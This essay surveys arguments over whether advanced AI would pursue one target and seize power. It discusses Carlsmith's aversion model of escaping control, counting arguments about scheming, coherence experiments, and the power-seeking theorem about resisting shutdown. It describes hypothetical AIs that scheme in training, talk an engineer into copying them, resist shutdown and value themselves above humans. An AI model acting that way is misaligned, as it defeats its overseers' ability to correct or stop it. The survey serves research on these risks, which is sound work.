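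A system could also have many motives, each with a limited role. It would differ from a maximiser only if its motives applied in some situations and not others, or if some of them could rule out an action whatever its results. Adding the motives together would only create a new quantity to maximise. If the library system maximised the number of books on the shelves plus the number of loans, anything left out of that sum would still be at risk.

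In 2022, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asked on LessWrong why an intelligent system should have one fixed outermost goal. Such a system could reconsider any other belief or habit, but never the goal that all its intelligence served. People, however, sometimes revise even their deepest aims after thinking about them. The question is a good one because the orthogonality thesis shows at most that a mind with a fixed goal is possible, and many arguments about AI assume that advanced systems will have one.

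A system can be far from a perfect maximiser and still be dangerous. An AI might have five goals, only one of which concerns outcomes, and as many biases as a person. If that one goal called for converting the Earth into granite spheres and the other four didn't protect people, the AI's inconsistency would do little to make it safe. It might even resist every human attempt to change its goals while they changed from time to time on their own.

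Defenders of mixed motives argue that the more interests a system has, the more likely it is that some of them favour people. Sceptics reply that those interests might get only a small share of the system's effort, or might be distorted versions of concern for human welfare. Nobody knows how such a system would settle conflicts among its motives. If Soares is right that a full superintelligence would behave as though it had a single goal, mixed motives would protect people only temporarily.

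### Motives for refusing

In an essay on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Carlsmith argues that the aim should be a system that follows instructions and refuses to resist shutdown, seize power or otherwise go rogue. He rejects the standard argument's premise that safe AI needs long-term motives that people would be happy to see optimised extremely hard. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that extreme optimisation of slightly wrong values would leave a future with almost no value. He also thinks current training methods probably produce motives that are slightly wrong, or even very strange.

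Yudkowsky uses the term "sovereign AI" for a system with values so good that people could let it shape the future without ever correcting it. Carlsmith points out that even a perfect sovereign would take over the world, though it would use its power well. A system that is supposed to leave people in charge must instead have motives that make it turn down opportunities to take control.

He divides an AI's decision to go rogue into four parts: how satisfied it is with its best permitted option, how much it wants the power it could gain, how much it fears failure, and how averse it is to the rogue actions themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI values its best permitted option at 6 points. Escaping human control would be worth 10 points if it worked and nothing if it failed, and the AI has an 80% chance of success. The attempt is worth 8 points on average, so the AI makes it.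 If the AI dislikes escaping enough to subtract 3 points, the attempt is worth only 5, and the AI takes the permitted option instead.

Any aversion above 2 points would have worked as well as 3. This is why Carlsmith thinks there is more room for error in motives for refusing than in a target for the whole future. He compares these motives to image models, which can be reliable enough to use even though they classify some specially altered pictures in ways no human would. The aversion only has to produce safe behaviour whenever the system actually meets a dangerous opportunity, whether or not it resembles human conscience.

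The example also shows how this could fail. If the AI valued power at 1,000 points, an aversion worth 3 points would make no difference. Or it might find a route to power that its aversion didn't cover. A system that objected to copying itself to an outside computer might persuade an engineer to do the copying. Alignment researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy, and Carlsmith admits that his argument doesn't rule it out. Nor does his argument show how to detect a system that is only pretending to have the right aversions, or how to make sure they hold the first time a failure would be disastrous.

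Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he published the essay, is most hopeful about systems of intermediate ability, which could help people make later systems safe. He thinks it is extremely dangerous to depend on the strange motives of AIs smarter than humans, and would want to stop doing so quickly. His argument therefore weakens the case for needing a perfect target quantity, but it does not provide a long-term alternative to one. It also depends on a system being able to do valuable work without caring much about long-term outcomes for their own sake.

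### Whether hard tasks require consequentialism

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, raised a similar possibility in a September 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, which was later published. He suggested that AI could become better than people at understanding the world while being much less inclined to act on it. For example, he expected that a system trained only to prove mathematical theorems could go far beyond human ability without having any goals about the real world. He took GPT-3, an early language model that could reason a little but hardly pursued anything, as some evidence for this.

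Yudkowsky replied that the two abilities have more in common than they seem to. He compared them to driving red and blue cars. Developers might train a system to refuse to drive blue cars, but they couldn't make it excellent at driving red ones and unable to drive blue ones. He argued that people prove theorems with the methods they developed for making hand axes and dealing with one another, so a system that learned to do mathematics deeply would also have learned much of what it needs to manipulate people.

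He allowed for exceptions. He thought a system might prove one theorem slightly beyond human reach by memorising a huge number of shallow patterns, and that an AI with the ability of a rather stupid person, trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world. He worried more about one at Einstein's level. Ngo replied that even if AI does have real-world goals at some level of intelligence, that level could be far above ours, and AI could help solve alignment before reaching it. The two disagreed mostly about where that level is and whether AI below it can do useful alignment research.

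Yudkowsky said that he had never had much luck explaining what the different abilities have in common, which makes his claim hard for anyone else to check. He did have a relevant success. Years earlier, he had argued that general methods would work across many subjects, and GPT-3 generalised even more widely than he had predicted.

Gillen and Barnett (2024), in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, give an argument that is easier to examine. (This is Peter Barnett, not the Matthew Barnett who wrote about GPT-4 and human values.) They consider AI that can do scientific work on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project, and argue as follows:

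1. People can specify such a task only by its result, because nobody knows the steps in advance.
2. Very few of the possible sequences of actions succeed.
3. The work keeps producing obstacles unlike any the system has met before.
4. The system can't have memorised a way past each one, so it must be able to recognise which new actions lead to the result.
5. It will therefore behave approximately like a consequentialist.

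The second step helps explain why these researchers don't consider quantilisers an adequate answer. If almost no ordinary plan succeeds, choosing from the best 1% of ordinary plans won't accomplish much. The argument also applies to any system that keeps finding ways round obstacles for years, even if it isn't a perfect maximiser or a superintelligence.

The weakest step is the last one, because being able to plan towards an outcome is different from being governed by a desire for outcomes. A hospital researcher may spend decades overcoming obstacles in the search for a cure and still refuse to experiment on patients without their consent. Carlsmith can accept the first four steps and claim that an AI could be like this researcher. Gillen and Barnett recognise that such constraints are possible, but doubt that training on outward behaviour would install them precisely enough. They also expect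 the system's abilities to change as it learns, which could make its earlier training a poor guide. Since both sides agree that some minds can do hard tasks safely, their disagreement is about the prediction problem.

Byrnes (2026) goes further in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, and a ruthless sociopath is his term for a system that would lie, cheat and steal whenever this served its ends and wouldn't care whether anyone lived or died. He argues that an AI that could found and run innovative companies for years would not be a random object, and that something would have to explain how it found the right actions. He agrees that it would be strange to expect ruthlessness from an object chosen at random, such as a clod of earth.

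Byrnes thinks only two explanations, consequentialism and imitation, work in practice. A system that imitates predicts what a skilled person would do and does that. He thinks language models are not ruthless by default because they mostly imitate people, who aren't ruthless. He expects consequentialist algorithms to be ruthless unless somebody works out how to prevent it. He cites the experience of programmers who built reinforcement learning systems before language models became dominant, and who regularly saw those systems exploit any flaw in an objective.

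Byrnes explains why he thinks imitation will not be enough by imagining millions of language models sealed in a box with a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years. People in a similar position invented language, science and industry without outside instruction. For the models to do the same, something would have to select which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that this selection would have to depend on what the ideas achieved, or errors would pile up. Over the centuries, the results would replace what the models had learned from human text, including their human-like kindness. He concludes that either language models never become superintelligent and another kind of AI does, or developers turn language models into consequentialists.

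The example of humanity supports only part of this. It suggests that open-ended invention needs some consequentialism, but most inventors were not ruthless. Byrnes agrees, and credits their evolved social instincts. A commenter on the essay asked whether a model could pick up something like these instincts from human text and keep them as it learned to invent. Byrnes replied that language models are good at imitating a person before and after a month of studying mathematics, but not at imitating the learning in a way that carries over to new subjects. This is a reason to doubt that imitation alone will produce open-ended invention, but it doesn't show that extra training for invention would remove the motives a model already had.

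The same commenter observed that developers were relying increasingly on reinforcement learning, so Byrnes's division between imitators and consequentialists may fit later models badly. A system that mixes the two could keep many human motives, lose them gradually, or lose them as soon as they got in the way of success. Byrnes expects the motives to disappear unless someone finds a new technique to preserve them. Carlsmith is encouraged that models learn human concepts such as honesty very early in training, before they become powerful, because this makes those concepts more likely to shape their motives. Neither can calculate how much reinforcement learning would overwhelm what a model learned earlier.

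### How coherent current models are

Experiments on existing models can at least show whether they have anything like a stable target. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on 500 written outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only the answers A and B. They then asked again with the order swapped and combined the results.

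One measure of coherence is how rarely a model's preferences run in a circle. A model that prefers a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a holiday and a holiday to a parrot has no consistent ranking of the three. If a model chose by tossing a coin, its preferences would be circular for a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. In the largest models, the figure was below 1%. Larger models also expressed more definite preferences and answered more consistently when the researchers varied how they presented the same choice.

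The researchers then gave each outcome a utility drawn from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts the result into a probability. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The closer such predictions come to a model's actual choices, the better a single utility scale describes it. The fit improved as models grew, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in a meaningful sense. They also reported disturbing values, including cases in which a model valued itself above humans.

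These results count against the view that a language model's preferences are just noise, but they are weaker evidence that it maximises anything. A consistent ranking could come from imitation, because human writing contains a great deal of information about which outcomes people consider better. A model could also rank outcomes without trying to bring any of them about, just as a film critic may rank 500 films consistently and have no wish to make one. Forced choices can make a preference look firmer than it is, since a model that would normally decline to choose between two outcomes has to pick A or B. Swapping the order of the options does correct for a model that always answers A, which would come out as indifferent between them.

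*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) looks at mistakes instead of preferences. It tests a theory that the researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed in 2023, according to which more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently, and a single goal describes them less well. The paper divides a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is a tendency towards a particular wrong answer, and variance is inconsistency between attempts. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared bias of 16 and no variance. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half is right on average, so it has no bias, but its variance is 16. Both models have a mean squared error of 16. The paper defines error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance, which is 0% for the first model and 100% for the second.

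In an artificial environment that the researchers built to study the effect, variance came to dominate as models grew larger. They link failures caused by bias to the pursuit of a wrong objective, and expect failures caused by variance to look more like industrial accidents. If the pattern held for much more powerful systems, developers would have reason to worry less about a relentless maximiser and more about an unreliable machine in charge of something important.

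However, error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model becomes better at reaching its goals. If squared bias fell from 10 to 1 and variance fell from 10 to 4, error-incoherence would rise from 50% to 80%, although the total error had fallen by three quarters. The measure also compares a model's answers with the ones the researchers wanted, so a system that pursued its own goal but behaved perfectly during testing would make no errors to analyse.

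The two papers' findings don't contradict each other, because a model could rank written outcomes consistently and still fail at long tasks in a different way each time, as people often do. Neither finding shows what would happen if developers trained the same models much harder to achieve results, which is the change Byrnes expects to matter. He thinks the good behaviour of language models is no evidence either way about the superintelligence he has in mind. Carlsmith thinks it should count for something, and complains that some people treat a model's bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations as a sign that alignment is hard, but don't treat good behaviour there as a sign that it is easier.

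## Setting the odds of catastrophe when the target is unknown

Experiments on current models don't settle what a far more capable system would pursue. Some people infer from this uncertainty that catastrophe is likely, and others that there is little to worry about. Both inferences fail for much the same reason: a probability estimate must be based on some information.

The symmetry rebuttal to the pessimists, at its strongest, is that not knowing what an AI would maximise gives us no reason to expect one outcome over another. This doesn't imply that AI is safe, or even that the odds are equal. But someone who concludes from our ignorance that the AI will probably kill us could just as well conclude that it will probably cure every disease. If one outcome is more likely, some fact about AI or about goals must make it so, and people who expect catastrophe need to say what that fact is.

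However, people who say they don't know what an AI would want often know a little more than that. They may know, for example, that its developers can't choose its goals. They still don't know what it would want, but if they expected it to be safe because developers would choose its goals, they should now be less confident. How much less depends on what sort of goals training tends to produce.

### Why ignorance does not give even odds

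Under the principle of indifference, possibilities we have no reason to tell apart get equal probability. When we don't know what an AI would maximise, the chance of catastrophe this gives depends on how we divide up the possibilities, even if our knowledge of AI stays the same. If we divide them into "catastrophe" and "safety", each gets 50%. If we list ten quantities the AI might maximise, only one of them safe, the chance of catastrophe is 90%. If we list ten ways the future might go, only one of them catastrophic, it is 10%.

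Philosophers have long known about this problem. In an example from Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with edges of up to one metre, and we know nothing else about their sizes. We want the probability that the next cube's edge will be half a metre or less. Such a cube has faces of at most a quarter of a square metre and a volume of at most an eighth of a cubic metre, so indifference gives a probability of 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8, depending on whether we apply it to edge length, face area or volume.

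| What we treat as equally likely | Chance that the edge is half a metre or less |
|---|---|
| Every edge length up to 1 metre | 50% |
| Every face area up to 1 square metre | 25% |
| Every volume up to 1 cubic metre | 12.5% |

Thorstad applies a similar trick to an argument about AI and shutdown. Roughly, the argument is that being switched off is a single state with no way out, whereas staying on leads to many states, so most ways of assigning value to the states would make an agent avoid shutdown. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent can settle in any of ten states, one of which is being switched off, and that each is equally likely to be its favourite. It then has a 10% chance of preferring to be off. If we replace the off state with 91 harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave, and all 100 states are equally likely to be its favourite, the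 chance that its favourite is harmless becomes 91%.

Thorstad calls this harmless region Dreamland. A defender of the original argument could say that any sophisticated agent would see through the trick and value all the sheep-counting states about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with that reply, but anyone who makes it concedes that the number of states was a poor guide to what the agent would want.

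Counting possibilities can make sense in some cases. If all we know is that one of the 1,000 people in a town is a murderer, it seems reasonable to give each of them a chance of about one in 1,000, because the town is already divided into people and we have no reason to divide it any other way. But there is no agreed way to divide an AI's possible goals into separate possibilities to count.

### Counting schemers

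The best-known recent counting argument is about scheming (behaving well in training to gain power later), which is narrower than catastrophe. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) considers a model that developers reward for collecting gold coins. A model that isn't a schemer would have to want gold coins, something closely correlated with them, or the reward itself. A schemer might want paperclips, staples or happiness, because collecting coins now could help it get more of any of these later. Far more goals are therefore compatible with scheming than with the alternatives, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

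The argument assumes that scheming would work as a strategy, which Carlsmith doubts for several reasons. It also reaches a different conclusion from the wider argument about maximisers. A model that isn't a schemer may still have harmful goals, and a schemer may never get the power it wants. Whether the argument holds therefore doesn't settle whether AI is safe or catastrophe is likely.

In 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticized this style of reasoning in AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Their main objection is that a parallel argument leads to a false conclusion about neural networks. A network overfits when it gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. There are vastly more ways to do this than to get both right, so by the logic of the counting argument, networks should almost always overfit.

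Single-digit addition shows how far wrong generalisations can outnumber correct ones. There are 100 problems, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, and 19 possible answers. Suppose a network has learned 90 of the problems perfectly. There are 19¹⁰, or about six trillion, ways to answer the remaining ten, and only one of them is entirely correct. A network that chose among them at random would probably get at most one of the ten right.

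Belrose and Pope use an experiment in which a network was trained on 992 of the 100 million four-digit addition problems. The number of ways to answer the rest has about 430 million digits. The proportion of these ways of answering that get even half of the new problems right is too small for standard mathematical software to calculate. Yet networks trained on this task learn to solve problems they haven't seen. Wider networks can represent more functions, most of them bad, but they usually generalise better than narrow ones.

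Neural networks can represent the bad solutions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by rewarding networks for doing badly on examples outside the training set. The resulting networks were almost perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new data. Their parameters were usually close to those of the good networks that ordinary training finds. In one case, ordinary training produced a network that was right on 98.5% of new examples, while the bad solutions all around it scored below 53% (guessing would score 50%).

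This convincingly refutes the argument that training will produce a bad network simply because most networks that fit the training data are bad. Its implications for scheming are less clear. Researchers test whether networks generalise by giving them new problems, and a competent schemer would pass those tests too. As Carlsmith pointed out in reply, a schemer pursues the same goal in training and afterwards, so it doesn't obviously violate whatever tendency makes networks generalise.

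### Whether goals are the right things to count

Belrose and Pope trace both counting arguments to the principle of indifference, which they reject. They also consider the philosopher Michael Huemer's restricted version, which applies only to the variable that explains the others. If a worker in the cube factory sets the edge length with a dial, indifference about edge lengths makes more sense than indifference about volumes. Similarly, if an AI had a separate component that held its goal and drove everything else, it might make sense to spread probability over the goals that component could hold.

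They argue that AI systems are unlikely to work like this, because keeping goals separate from the machinery that pursues them is inefficient and training tends to produce more specialised systems. They think a "goal" is usually a convenient description of patterns in behaviour. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier trained on past cases rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. Searching through more plans would more likely turn up ones that fool the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room for ever without operating on anyone. It would not lead the system to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery.

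The example shows that a score inside a system need not become the goal of the whole system. But the imagined classifier learned from records of ordinary operations, and a system that could plan and carry out projects for years might be different. Carlsmith replies that some goals clearly explain behaviour. He buys a ticket to New York because he wants to go there, and he can represent both the goal and how the ticket helps him achieve it. An AI that reasoned in the same way would have goals in a fairly full sense, but we would still need to know how training had produced them before we could assign probabilities.

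Turner makes the related criticism that the counting argument counts the wrong things, because many settings of a network's parameters can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a tiny network has 1,000 possible settings. Nine hundred of them produce one pattern of behaviour, and each of the other 100 produces a different one. Counting patterns gives the first a chance of about 1%, since it is one of 101, but counting settings gives it 90%. Turner thinks a better argument would have to estimate what share of the settings leads to scheming, which is much harder than listing goals.

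Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who has defended counting arguments, agrees that counting patterns of behaviour is a mistake, but says he never meant that. He would be happy to count parameter settings, but doesn't think anyone understands them well enough to count them. Turner replies that an argument nobody can carry out provides almost no evidence. Turner is unusually well placed to criticise this kind of reasoning because he was lead author of the best-known theorem behind the shutdown argument and now describes two of his own papers as irrelevant counting arguments. He adds that he has not shown alignment to be easy, and that he worries about people deliberately turning AI models into autonomous agents and giving them large projects.

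Byrnes defends a version of counting that gives more weight to simple possibilities. If a description uses fewer symbols, the leftover symbols can take any value, so a simple possibility corresponds to many complete descriptions. He thinks this count correctly predicts that networks will generalise, because the rule for addition is much simpler than a list of arbitrary answers. But he doesn't think it favours safe goals, because a goal read from whatever happens to be in the computer's memory is simpler to specify than helpfulness, and a capable schemer with almost any goal would give the right answers in training.

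A critic in the same discussion asked what counting the possible goals still added once they were weighted by simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that its chance of heads is close to 60%. The critic also pointed to the CoinRun experiments, in which systems learned to seek the coin much more reliably when it was moved in a small percentage of the training levels, even though a vast number of strange rules would also have fitted those levels.

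Byrnes replies that the CoinRun system was far too simple to scheme, so its success shows little about systems that could. He would accept that counting provides negligible evidence for catastrophe if there were other reasons to rule out capable schemers. This narrows the disagreement to how training would shape a system that already understood its situation and could plan far ahead. Deception takes extra reasoning, because a schemer must track both what it wants and what it must appear to want. Training might therefore favour honest systems, and Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage outweighs the benefit of having a simpler goal.

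### Strict and hazy counting

Carlsmith anticipated much of this in his 2023 report. He used the name "strict counting argument" for the direct inference from "there are more possible schemers" to "training probably selects a schemer", and said that he did not put most weight on it. He compared it to arguing that nobody will ever build a car because most arrangements of car parts aren't cars. The car argument fails because engineers don't arrange the parts at random.

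Training can quickly overcome even a huge initial majority of schemer-like goals. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ of them for every other goal, a ratio of more than a million trillion trillion to one. If each step of training can rule out half of the schemer-like goals that remain, 100 steps are enough to cancel that advantage, and a large training run may take more than a million. Whether training selects against scheming at all therefore matters much more than the initial ratio.

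Carlsmith does take the hazy counting argument seriously. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still do well in training, so without a good reason to think that training will avoid them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He admits that this argument is informal and unprincipled. Overall, he estimated that training an advanced, goal-directed model by standard methods would produce a schemer about 25% of the time. Belrose and Pope reply that one could make an equally hazy argument for overfitting, which experiments have refuted, and they put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

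Carlsmith replies with the example of a man called Bob, who went to a restaurant in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. With no other information, it seems reasonable to think that Bob probably went to a Chinese restaurant. Then we learn that on another day he could have gone to any of 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses or one escape room, and that he played golf. Carlsmith doubts that this should change our view of the restaurant much. It would be different if we learned that Bob sought out Mexican food in other towns. Similarly, he thinks the overfitting results matter only if they show that training disfavours schemers in particular.

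He is partly right. Suppose we start by thinking it equally likely that Bob picks venues at random or that he chooses a type of venue by taste, with each type equally likely to be his favourite. The chance that he ate Chinese food is then about 62%. Someone who picked at random would play golf only about 9% of the time, compared with 33% for someone who chose by taste, so learning that Bob played golf makes it more likely that he follows his tastes. The chance of Chinese food then falls to about 46%, which is a real drop but still far above 0.1%. To justify a figure that low, Belrose and Pope need strong evidence about what training favours, not only the failure of an earlier guess.

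Belrose and Pope do give some reasons to think scheming is unlikely. They say, for instance, that deep networks behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning difficult, and that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do. A schemer would need to plan and then change its behaviour abruptly when it saw a chance to escape. These points are relevant, but Belrose and Pope presented them very briefly and left the details for later. A commenter who found both counting arguments weak still thought it too early for anyone to put the odds of scheming as low as 0.1%, and considered it more plausible that developers would reward deceptive behaviour by accident.

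The dispute has since widened from scheming to the whole case for catastrophe. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares that case to creationist claims that useful proteins are too rare for evolution to have found. Those claims ignore that selection works step by step and that working proteins resemble one another. The proteins people use to see red and green, for example, are about 96% alike. Developers also start from existing systems and human data, so Gyges argues that the vast number of possible minds is weak evidence about which ones they are likely to build.

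Gyges believes that counting has always been the core of MIRI's position, and cites an old passage warning about a superintelligence with a randomly generated utility function. MIRI's claim that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours sounds like a claim about the size of the space of possible preferences. But its comparison with natural selection is a different kind of argument, because natural selection was not random and humans still ended up wanting things it had not favoured for their own sake. The history of proteins shows that selection can find rare things that work, but not that selection for good performance will find safe motives.

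In a 2026 LessWrong discussion of counting arguments, one participant claimed that friendly goals would make up a tiny share of almost any reasonable space of goals unless someone added a great deal of specific information. Another replied, in a comparison much like the one about proteins, that evolution easily produces legs even though perhaps only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs. The second participant did not conclude that safe AI would be easy, because nobody knows how hard it is to design a training process that produces "doesn't kill people" as reliably as evolution produces legs. Training adds a great deal of specific information, and the disagreement is over whether it is the right kind.

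### Inferring safety from uncertainty

Uncertainty is no better as an argument for safety. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) argued that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a radical new technology, just as nobody had much idea early on what the printing press or fossil fuels would lead to. He wrote that "radical agnosticism is the correct response" to predictions of existential risk, and that all specific scenarios are fairly unlikely. He called existential risk from AI a distant possibility, like every other imaginable future, and concluded that society should go ahead with AI.

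Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). "MR" is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, and the fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. People would have no idea what was about to happen and would not find that reassuring.

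Alexander considers several ways to rescue the inference. One is to start from a very low risk, because inventions have almost never threatened to wipe out humanity. He answers that one could just as well count the times a more intelligent human-like species replaced its predecessor, and start from a very high risk. The answer depends on the choice of comparison, just as it depended on the choice of division in the cube factory. Another way is to list 100 things the aliens might do, only one of which is to kill everyone, and give each a 1% chance. But anyone who could think of another 100 harmless possibilities could halve the estimated risk without learning anything about the aliens.

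Cowen makes the same mistake in his claim about specific scenarios. Each scenario may be unlikely, but many of them could end in catastrophe. If there are 200 equally likely scenarios and 40 end in catastrophe, each has a probability of only 0.5%, but the chance of catastrophe is 20%.

Alexander makes a similar mistake himself when he says that we should give a statement a probability of 50% if we are totally uncertain about it. His example is "bloxors are greeblic", which uses made-up words. But "all bloxors are red", "all bloxors are blue" and "all bloxors are green" can't each have a probability of 50%, because at most one of them is true. He estimated a 33% chance that AI would cause human extinction, so he was not relying on total uncertainty there.

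Uncertainty was only part of Cowen's case. He supported work on alignment and had funded some of it. He expected the benefits of AI to outweigh the harms considerably, and he thought that stopping would not preserve the familiar, stable world because that world was ending anyway. He also observed that stories of destruction are easier to tell than stories about how a complicated society holds together, so people who argue about the future at length may talk themselves into pessimism. These are real arguments, but they need evidence about AI, international politics and human judgement, which radical agnosticism can't provide.

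### Putting weights on the targets

A better approach is to ask how likely training is to produce each kind of target and how dangerous each would be. The chance of catastrophe is then

P(catastrophe) = Σ P(targetᵢ) × P(catastrophe | targetᵢ).

Each term multiplies the weight on a kind of target by its catastrophe rate, the probability of catastrophe if the system has a target of that kind. For illustration, suppose there are only three kinds of target: following instructions, getting high scores for their own sake, and some alien goal with no clear connection to what the developers wanted. The numbers below are invented.

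| Kind of target | Catastrophe rate | First set of weights | Contribution | Second set of weights | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 2% | 60% | 1.2% | 90% | 1.8% |
| Seeking high scores | 30% | 30% | 9.0% | 8% | 2.4% |
| Alien goal | 90% | 10% | 9.0% | 2% | 1.8% |
| Total | | 100% | 19.2% | 100% | 6.0% |

In both cases, alien goals could outnumber the others by a trillion to one. Dividing them into a thousand varieties would make no difference, because the varieties would share the same 10% or 2%. This removes the problem with the principle of indifference, as long as the weights reflect what training does and not how many goals someone lists.

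Both sets of weights make instruction-following the most likely result, but the chance of catastrophe under the second is less than a third of that under the first. In the first set, alien goals have a weight of only 10% but account for nearly half the danger. Someone who considered the two sets equally plausible would put the chance of catastrophe at 12.6%. Deep uncertainty about AI therefore doesn't require an estimate of 50% or justify an estimate of zero.

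The rates matter as much as the weights. If score-seeking systems were easy to contain and had a catastrophe rate of 10%, the first total would fall from 19.2% to 13.2%. If instrumental convergence led most of them to seize power and their rate was 70%, the total would rise to 31.2%. Byrnes expects that training systems heavily for results will make them ruthless, which implies a large weight on dangerous targets. Belrose and Pope think that training strongly favours the behaviour its data illustrate, which implies a small weight. Thorstad mostly disputes the rates, because he doubts that a system with somewhat wrong goals would want power badly enough to disempower humanity.

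In this calculation, Carlsmith's figure of about 25% is the probability that one kind of advanced system would be a schemer, not the probability of catastrophe. If half of such schemers caused a catastrophe, scheming would add about 12.5 percentage points to the total risk from those systems. Other motives would add to that total, and there would be no such risk if nobody built systems of that kind.

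Some people would refuse to give any numbers, arguing that nobody understands the process well enough. They have a good case, because precise estimates can make guesses look like measurements. But anyone who decides whether to build, delay or restrict a system still has to treat some risks as worth taking. A range such as 6% to 19% may be more honest than a single figure, and it lets other people see which weights and rates cause the disagreement.

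### Who has to prove what

People also disagree about who should have to prove their case. Thorstad argues that it would take a strong argument to support a claim as strong as that many AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. That is a reasonable standard for accepting the claim, but failing to meet it doesn't make the claim false or entitle developers to assume their systems are safe. Alexander criticises a similar mistake from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when doctors said there was no evidence that the virus could spread between people and treated this as a reason not to take precautions, even though nobody had yet studied the question.

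The same standard applies to claims of safety. "AI will almost certainly kill everyone" and "the chance of scheming is 0.1% or less" are both strong claims, and refuting one doesn't establish the other. If Belrose and Pope have refuted the counting argument, someone who believed in scheming only because of that argument should return to the estimate they would have without it. Those estimates vary widely, partly because there is no agreed default for a technology without close precedents.

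How much proof to demand before acting depends on the harm at stake as well as the probability. Suppose a precaution is certain to prevent a catastrophe that would do 100 times as much harm as the precaution itself. It is worth taking if the chance of catastrophe is above 1%, so someone who estimates 6% and someone who estimates 19.2% should both take it. If the catastrophe would do only ten times as much harm, the threshold rises to 10%, and only the person who estimates 19.2% should take it. Real precautions also work imperfectly, and if AI is delayed, people it would have saved could die.

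Cowen anticipates being asked whether anyone would board a plane without knowing whether it could land safely. Most people would refuse at a 6% risk of a crash, and the burden of proof would be on the airline to show that the plane was safe, not on them to show that it would crash. Cowen answers that passengers can stay at home, whereas society is leaving its familiar world whether or not it builds AI. If he is right, both building AI and holding back carry serious risks, and advocates of either course need to compare them. But if a delay would leave people about as safe as they are now, it is more reasonable to put the burden of proof on the developers, even for someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely.

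## Whether most targets would lead a maximiser to seize power

If almost every target calls for the same means, it might be possible to predict what an AI would do without knowing its target. This argument is the main attempt to break the symmetry between expecting catastrophe and expecting safety, and it relies on instrumental convergence. To justify a high catastrophe rate, instrumental convergence must hold in a strong form, where the best available plan for most targets involves taking power away from people.

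### The chess robot and the digits of π

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that an AI with a harmless goal may still be harmful. He described several "drives", tendencies he expected in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers explicitly counteracted them. The published version, Omohundro (2008), opens with a chess-playing robot. Without special precautions, he argued, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety.

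A chess robot can't win games while it is switched off. It needs computing power to choose its moves, and *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later statement of the argument, adds that money would let it buy chess books and hire tutors. It would also have a reason to spread copies of itself over a wide area, so that losing one would matter less.

Bostrom lists five convergent means: survival, keeping one's present goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources. Gallow recounts in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom thinks even a system that only wanted to calculate the digits of π would often have a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources, which include human bodies, and to eliminate potential threats, which might include people.

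These examples show that power would be useful for many goals, but not that seizing it would be the best plan. A chess book might raise the robot's chance of winning its next game from 50% to 50.1%, but robbing a bookshop to get one would be a bad plan if the police might confiscate the robot. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument also needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

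### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, looked for a proof that would not depend on well-chosen examples. They model the world as a finite set of states and give each state a reward. This reward function is the agent's target, whatever its origin. An optimal policy is a rule for moving between states that earns as much reward as possible.

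Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one permanent outcome, or continue, which lets it settle permanently in outcome A, B or C. It maximises its average reward over the long run, so only the final outcome matters. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four outcomes.

| Outcome with the reward of 4 | Number of orders | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 6 | Shut down |
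| A | 6 | Continue |
| B | 6 | Continue |
| C | 6 | Continue |

Continuing is optimal in 18 of the 24 orders, or three quarters. If it led to a choice of 999 outcomes instead of three, the share would be 99.9%. The calculation doesn't depend on what the outcomes are like.

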